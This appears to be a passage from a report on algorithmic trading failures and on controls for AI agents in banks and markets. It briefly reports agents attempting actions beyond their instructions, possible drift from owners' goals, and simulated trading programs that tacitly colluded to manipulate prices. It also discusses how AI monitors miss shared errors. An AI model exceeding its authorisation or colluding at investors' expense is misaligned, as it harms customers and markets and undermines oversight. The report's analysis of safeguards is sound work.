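Exchanges add further protection with circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone when prices move too far. Many exchanges pause a single stock after a sharp move. American exchanges also halt all share trading if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close.

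Circuit breakers are a poor substitute for a firm's own limits, because they respond only after the price has moved. Knight traded 154 stocks by mistake. A pause triggered by a 10% move would have covered the 37 where its trading was heaviest and prices moved at least that far, but Knight could have kept losing money on many of the others. The 4% fall in Europe would not have triggered a market-wide halt set at 7%.

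A pause gives investors time to find out whether there is any real news. It also protects them from errors that a firm's own controls have failed to stop.

### The cost of stopping

Stopping a trading system does not remove the positions it has built. If prices had moved another 1% against all of Knight's unwanted positions, it would have lost a further $66.5 million. A firm that halts its software therefore needs a way for staff to sell unwanted shares or buy back shares it has sold short. A kill switch that also blocked these trades could increase the loss.

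Blocking one of two linked orders can create a new risk. In May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and bought 2 million shares before the closing auction ended. They didn't see the rejected sale until afterwards. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit worked as intended, but Citigroup's monitoring system didn't show that the two orders were linked.

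Other investors may suffer too. Algorithmic trading firms are a major source of liquidity, making it easier for others to buy and sell without moving the price much. If many of them stop when prices fall, people who need to sell will find fewer buyers and may push prices down further. Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares, while SMARS handled 1% or a little more. Disconnecting SMARS would therefore have disrupted the market much less than shutting down the whole firm.

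A firm also has to decide how sure it must be before stopping. Suppose p is the probability that an alarm is real, r is the loss per minute if it is, t is the time needed to investigate, and C is the cost of a needless halt. Stopping first and investigating afterwards is cheaper if

p × r × t > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an investigation takes five minutes and a needless halt costs $2 million. At Knight's loss of about $10 million a minute, the firm should stop trading if the chance of a real fault is above roughly 4%. At Citigroup's average of about $3.5 million a minute, the threshold is about 10%. Staff don't know the loss rate in advance, but they can estimate it from how fast the position is growing. Staff at both firms should have stopped trading long before they were certain of the cause. To act that quickly, they need to know beforehand that managers won't punish them for a reasonable false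 alarm.

### What regulators found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate controls that act before an order reaches the market. Many checked orders on their own servers, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

The weaknesses were mostly in testing and responsibility. Some firms' simulations were too simple or didn't cover enough market conditions. Others had no documented procedure for testing their algorithms, much as Knight had none for installing its code. Firms that used vendors' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulations, and some didn't properly understand how the algorithms had been developed. In some firms, it wasn't clear who was responsible for a control, or compliance staff didn't understand it well enough to challenge it.

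Better firms tested their algorithms against past periods of market stress and updated the tests after each new period. They also introduced algorithms gradually, starting with small trades that staff examined closely. Knight had also installed its code in stages, but the new programme did not start until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not show how the eighth server would handle real orders.

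The FCA's findings are encouraging but rest largely on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. Knight's self-assessment had also been positive. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator asked two of the firms for attestations, which are formal commitments from senior managers. As of September 2025, it had not requested any more data from firms since completing the review.

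National regulators reviewed controls across the EU in 2024, after a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022, and ESMA's briefing followed that review. Most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but their practices differed and were not always robust. The briefing sets out what regulators should expect of firms, but it is not binding (ESMA, 2026).

EU rules require firms to test that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. This helps prevent crashes, but it would not have found Knight's fault, because SMARS could send millions of orders without failing. The PRA criticized Citigroup for testing each program separately and not following an order through all of them. A better test would enter a $444 billion basket and trace it to a simulated exchange, which could have revealed the missing hard block, the unreadable pop-up and the filtered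 alerts together. To test the staff as well, the bank could run the test without telling the monitoring desks in advance.

The rules on hard blocks, monitoring and kill switches also apply to firms that use AI for trading. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, doesn't apply to trading algorithms because they are not currently among the Act's high-risk uses. ESMA advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm when they retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. A firm could miss such a change if it compared each new version only with the previous one, so it should also compare it with the last version it fully tested.

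## AI agents in banks and markets

A trading algorithm does one narrow job, such as splitting an order into smaller ones, so a firm can set limits for that job beforehand. An AI agent built on a large language model instead receives a goal in ordinary words, plans the steps and carries them out with the tools it can access, such as a web browser or a payment system. Banks therefore have to oversee sequences of actions that nobody specified in advance. Most banks give their own agents little authority, and in October 2026 several large American banks announced restrictions on the agents their customers use.

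### A chain of permitted steps

Suppose a customer asks an agent to keep her savings wherever they earn the most interest. The agent reads her balances, finds a better rate, opens an account and moves £9,000 into it. The new account requires 30 days' notice for withdrawals, so her mortgage payment fails a week later. She had authorised every step the agent took, but she had not agreed to miss a mortgage payment. A bank employee checking the transfer would have seen an ordinary payment between two accounts in her name.

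Limits on single steps can fail in a similar way. An agent allowed to spend up to £1,000 at a time can make 15 payments of £900 and spend £13,500 without breaking its limit. Knight Capital's software likewise sent small orders that were individually harmless.

Mistakes also accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 steps, assuming that mistakes are independent and the agent doesn't correct them.

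### What agents do in finance today

The most detailed figures come from a Bank of England and FCA survey of 196 British firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% of firms had agents that act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

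Fewer than 10% of surveyed firms used or planned to use agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The shares for the whole sector could be different.

Another survey seems to contradict these results. CIO Dive reports that the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance found agents at 62% of financial firms, and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. But an autonomous agent might sort emails or send money, and a survey that doesn't separate these uses is a poor measure of risk.

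The named deployments in live use are mostly cautious:

- BNY, an American bank, has an agent that validates payment instructions. Another finds weaknesses in the bank's software and writes code to fix them, but asks a manager for approval, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*.
- Agents at the Swiss bank UBS send financial advisers thousands of alerts a day, for example when a client's annuity is about to mature, InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* reports.
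- The American broker Robinhood offers accounts in which a customer's agent can act with a separate pot of money, set limits and a kill switch. The customer bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

Other projects are still trials. JPMorgan Chase is piloting Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*. The FCA's testing programmes include several pilots of payments by agents. *From prompts to payments* describes a simulation in which an agent managed a bank's cash and passed unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to a person. This is promising, but a simulation can test an agent only on the kinds of fraud its designers thought of.

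JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater still don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

### Why American banks restricted agents

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an assistant that carries out tasks for its users. Some people gave agents like this their bank passwords. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that a bank's systems can't tell such an agent from the customer, and give it the same permissions. Between 13 and 20 October, four large institutions announced or tightened their policies:

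| Institution | Policy on outside agents | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them from accounts | Share balances and other data through approved providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Use Schwab's own assistant; Schwab is developing read-only connections |
| Citigroup | Doesn't let them log in or make transactions | Share limited data through approved providers |
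| Wells Fargo | Doesn't block them outright | Use them at their own risk |

Bank of America has also limited agents' access while it works out who is liable for the payments they make. It believes a person should approve money leaving an account, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*.

There is little evidence of harm so far. Axios reported that some agents had attempted actions beyond their instructions, but Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents although it had not seen any rogue ones on its systems. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Banks can reasonably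 act before customers lose money because transfers are hard to recover.

Banks also have a commercial reason to block outside agents. American current accounts pay an average of 0.1% interest, and an agent could move idle cash into accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn nothing. Apollo's chief economist calculated that paying 3% on this money would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings, The Paypers reports. JPMorgan's Smart Cash would do a similar job under the bank's own control. Since blocking outside agents shields banks from competition as well as protecting customers from some errors, regulators should check how much each reason contributes to the decision to block them.

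Read-only access is a sensible compromise for now. In the savings example above, the agent could have told the customer about the better rate and left the transfer to her. Morgan Stanley takes a different approach. In June, it disclosed that it was opening its stock-plan platforms to agents its corporate clients build. It can agree the connection with the client in advance, so it knows who is logging in.

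### Breeden's case for new safeguards

In her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, questioned whether human approval can remain the main safeguard. She said financial rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and relying on a person for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". Finance may therefore need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability.

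A rough calculation supports her. Suppose a bank's agents carry out 5,000 tasks a day with 40 steps each. If staff spent 30 seconds approving each step, they would need about 1,670 hours a day, or the working time of nearly 240 people. Almost all the steps would be routine, so many staff would probably stop looking closely.

Breeden's second concern is that agents may respond to the same trigger in the same way and worsen a market fall. They might also drift from the objectives their owners gave them. Breeden noted that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but said this could change quickly.

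Herding is hard to detect by testing one agent at a time. Suppose 100 agents each sell on one day in ten. If n is the number of agents, p the probability that each one sells and ρ the correlation between any two agents' decisions, then

variance in the number of sellers = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

If 100 AI agents each sell on one day in ten and act independently, an average of ten sell each day, with a standard deviation of three. If the correlation between their decisions is 0.3, the average is still ten, but the standard deviation rises to about 17. Few agents then sell on most days, but on a bad day a large part of the market sells at once. A firm that tests only its own agent can't detect this difference, because the agent sells on one day in ten in both cases.

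Many agents may also depend on the same suppliers. In the British survey, the three largest providers accounted for 54% of firms' connections to outside AI models, according to Lewis Silkin. Only 24% of firms said they understood third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, 凤凰网 reports. A faulty update from one supplier could therefore affect many firms on the same day.

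Breeden suggested studying whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether regulators need circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI causes a collapse. She did not propose a finished rule, but CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reported a potential shift by the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

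A switch that stopped only AI agents would have to identify their orders, including those that a person started and an agent completed. It would also carry the same risks as halting a trading firm, such as leaving linked trades half finished. Stopping all trading for a few minutes does not require telling agents from people, and exchanges already know how to do it.

### What simulated markets have shown

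Central banks have begun to test herding in simulations. In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents manage portfolios in an artificial market, and researchers compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to find out which conditions make the agents' decisions more alike. They also plan to examine how stress amplifies this behaviour and to test ways of changing it, according to BIS's project summary. The work was still under way in November, Business Quarter reports.

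A study in the European Central Bank (ECB)'s working paper series already has results, though they don't represent the ECB's own views. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, tested AI investors in a simplified run on an investment fund. The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can withdraw early. An investor who withdraws receives 1. To pay this, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so each withdrawal hurts those who stay. If W investors withdraw, everyone who stays receives

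(50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.7, an investor who stays receives 1.40 if nobody withdraws, but only about 0.92 if all 29 others do. The best choice therefore depends on what the others do. In theory, everyone should withdraw if θ is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.76. Between these values, the fund can survive or suffer a run, depending on what investors expect.

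Anand and colleagues gave the same description to 30 separate copies of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong, every copy made the right choice. In the middle range, the copies disagreed about what the others would do, so some withdrew and others stayed. When each copy instead received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength, they behaved much more alike and withdrew at around the threshold the theory predicts, about 0.57 with these numbers.

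The team also tested Q-learning, a simpler trial-and-error method already common in algorithmic trading. These investors coordinated well, but when the fund could default, they withdrew too often, even from strong funds. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner permanently avoids an option after a few bad experiences. At θ = 0.8, the fund pays 2 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing, so staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays. Each default lowers the program's estimate of that value by 10%. Five defaults in a row would reduce an estimate of 1.6 to about 0.94, less than the 1 it gets by withdrawing. The program then withdraws, and unless it experiments, it never learns that staying was better. Similarly, a lender that refuses a whole group of applicants never learns whether they would have repaid.

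The results complicate Breeden's warning, because identical copies of a language model don't always act alike and the simpler algorithms caused more unnecessary withdrawals. But the language-model test used a single model that made one decision, without news or moving prices. Real trading agents would receive the same news and respond to each other's trades, which could make their behavior more or less alike. Regulators would need to test several models over many rounds to judge whether herding is likely.

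Agents could also learn to cooperate at other investors' expense. 凤凰网 describes a study from the Wharton business school in which simulated trading programs reached the same result as price manipulation by repeatedly responding to each other, without communicating. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November of collusion, volatility and a loss of liquidity. Collusion would be difficult to prove, because the programs need no agreement and no individual trade has to break a rule.

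### Controls for a single agent

A bank's most dependable control over an AI agent is to give it narrow permissions. BNY's agents can't reach most company information, and the connections Schwab is developing would let outside agents read balances but not move money. If the bank's own server enforces the restriction, it works even when the agent misunderstands its instructions. Dose limits on insulin pumps and hard blocks on trades work the same way. But Deloitte warns that misconfigured permissions could let an agent change documents or get stuck in loops that are hard to detect. Even a read-only agent can leak private data.

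Spending limits cap losses if they apply to total spending as well as to each payment. If an agent can spend £500 a day and its owner notices a fault after three days, the loss is at most £1,500. Citigroup's mistaken basket is good evidence for such limits. Limits on each customer's agent give much less protection against a fault that affects everyone. If the same update caused the agents of 200,000 customers to overspend for three days, the total loss could reach £300 million. The company that runs the agents therefore also needs a limit on their combined spending.

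People can approve just the steps that the agent can't undo, such as sending money to a new payee. At 5,000 tasks a day, as in the earlier example, one two-minute approval per task would take about 167 hours, a tenth of the time needed to approve every step. The evidence for this control is mixed. It gives the reviewer more time per decision, but doctors often accept wrong advice from software, and a Citigroup trader dismissed a screen full of warnings. Deloitte expects approval to become rubber-stamping when volumes are high. The reviewer should at least see the whole plan. A customer who read "move £9,000 to an account with 30 days' notice; mortgage due in seven days" would have a fair chance of noticing that the money wouldn't be available in time.

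Complete logs let investigators reconstruct what an agent did, as regulators did at Knight and Citigroup. They don't prevent the first error, but they let auditors check the whole sequence of actions. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for IT auditors, says that auditors have traditionally tested individual steps, such as whether a payment matches its authorisation. With agents, they must also test how one action leads to the next, including on unexpected paths. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps can follow nearly 10 million paths, so no one can test them all. Auditors can instead draw a random sample of completed tasks and follow each from the instruction to the result. If they sampled only individual payments, they would find nothing wrong with the 15 payments of £900. Dimitriadis also recommends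 reassessing the controls when a company updates the model, changes its instructions, connects a new tool or widens the agent's authority.

A log is more useful if it shows who authorised the agent. The FIDO Alliance, which develops secure login standards, is working on digital credentials that an agent could present to prove whom it represents and what that person has allowed. Banks could then let in an approved agent and reject one that only has a password, but digital identity systems are still fragmented, especially in the United States.

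A second AI model can monitor the agent and stop suspicious actions much faster than a person can. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent makes 100 errors and the monitor catches 90% of those it can recognise. If it can recognise all 100, it misses 10. If it can't recognise 40 of them because it has the same weakness as the agent, it catches 54 of the other 60 and misses 46 in total. A bank should therefore choose a monitor from a different developer and give it information the agent didn't use, such as the customer's upcoming bills. It should also test the monitor with errors planted in realistic tasks.

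The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government about their AI agents. Only 65% said they could halt an agent immediately, and 52% said they monitored most or all of their agents live. Among organisations that reported an incorrect action, 77% of those with monitoring, detection and recovery for most of their agents had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. The difference is encouraging, but it could arise because better-run organisations both buy more controls and make fewer serious mistakes. The figures are also self-reported, and an organisation without good monitoring may not know about the errors it missed.

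### Are the existing rules enough?

The FCA thinks it can manage agents with the powers it has. Its rules don't depend on the technology a firm uses, so they already cover agents. Jessica Rusu, a senior FCA official, told Reuters that the regulator would hold senior managers responsible for wrongdoing and apply its consumer duty, which requires firms to put customers' interests first (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). The FCA's *The Mills Review* argued in July 2026 that fast progress in AI is no reason to rush to write rules. In October, the FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was not asking for new powers. Most firms at roundtables held by the PRA also saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, though they would have to pay to comply with them.

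There is a good argument for this position, because a detailed rule for today's agents could be out of date within a year, while a manager who is personally responsible has a reason to keep up with new risks. But the Treasury Committee had warned in January that the regulators' "wait-and-see approach" exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the charge in April and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations.

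The existing rules suit a bank's own agents better than those its customers bring. A bank can name the manager responsible for its payment agent, but no one at the bank chose or tested Muse. Holding managers responsible also does little about herding, which can happen even when each firm's agent works as intended. The Financial Policy Committee made this point in November. It judged that agents still have a limited role in the most important parts of the financial system, but called for stronger safeguards as agents gain authority, according to Business Quarter.

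British regulators have started to fill some of these gaps. The FCA plans a framework for agents that covers their identity, the authority customers delegate to them and who is accountable. The Legal 500 reports that the FCA will also extend its major-incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses. Reports of near misses are especially useful for rare failures, because regulators can learn from them before anyone loses money. The Treasury intends to consult on how payment rules should apply to agents.

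According to CNA, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, called in June for tighter safeguards and said that agents make human oversight particularly difficult. It has since set out 12 practices for adopting AI, covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incidents. The FSB can't impose these practices on banks, so their effect depends on national regulators.

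Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Banks Are Embracing AI* that American and European bank regulators are also scrutinising agents. The American guidance on model risk excludes agents, but the Dallas Fed told banks in September that it expects them to combine innovation with controls, testing and accountability. In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to agents that score people's credit, while firms that use agents to trade must already follow the rules for algorithmic trading.

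None of this settles who pays when a customer's agent makes a transfer she didn't want. American officials privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and think the law may need clarifying, according to The Paypers. Meanwhile, the banks are addressing the question in their contracts. From 1 January 2027, JPMorgan's terms will treat a customer who gives an agent access as having authorised everything it does, National Law Review reports. Wells Fargo's terms also disclaim any duty to monitor agents. Under terms like these, the customer in the savings example would count as having authorised every action the agent took, because she gave it her password.
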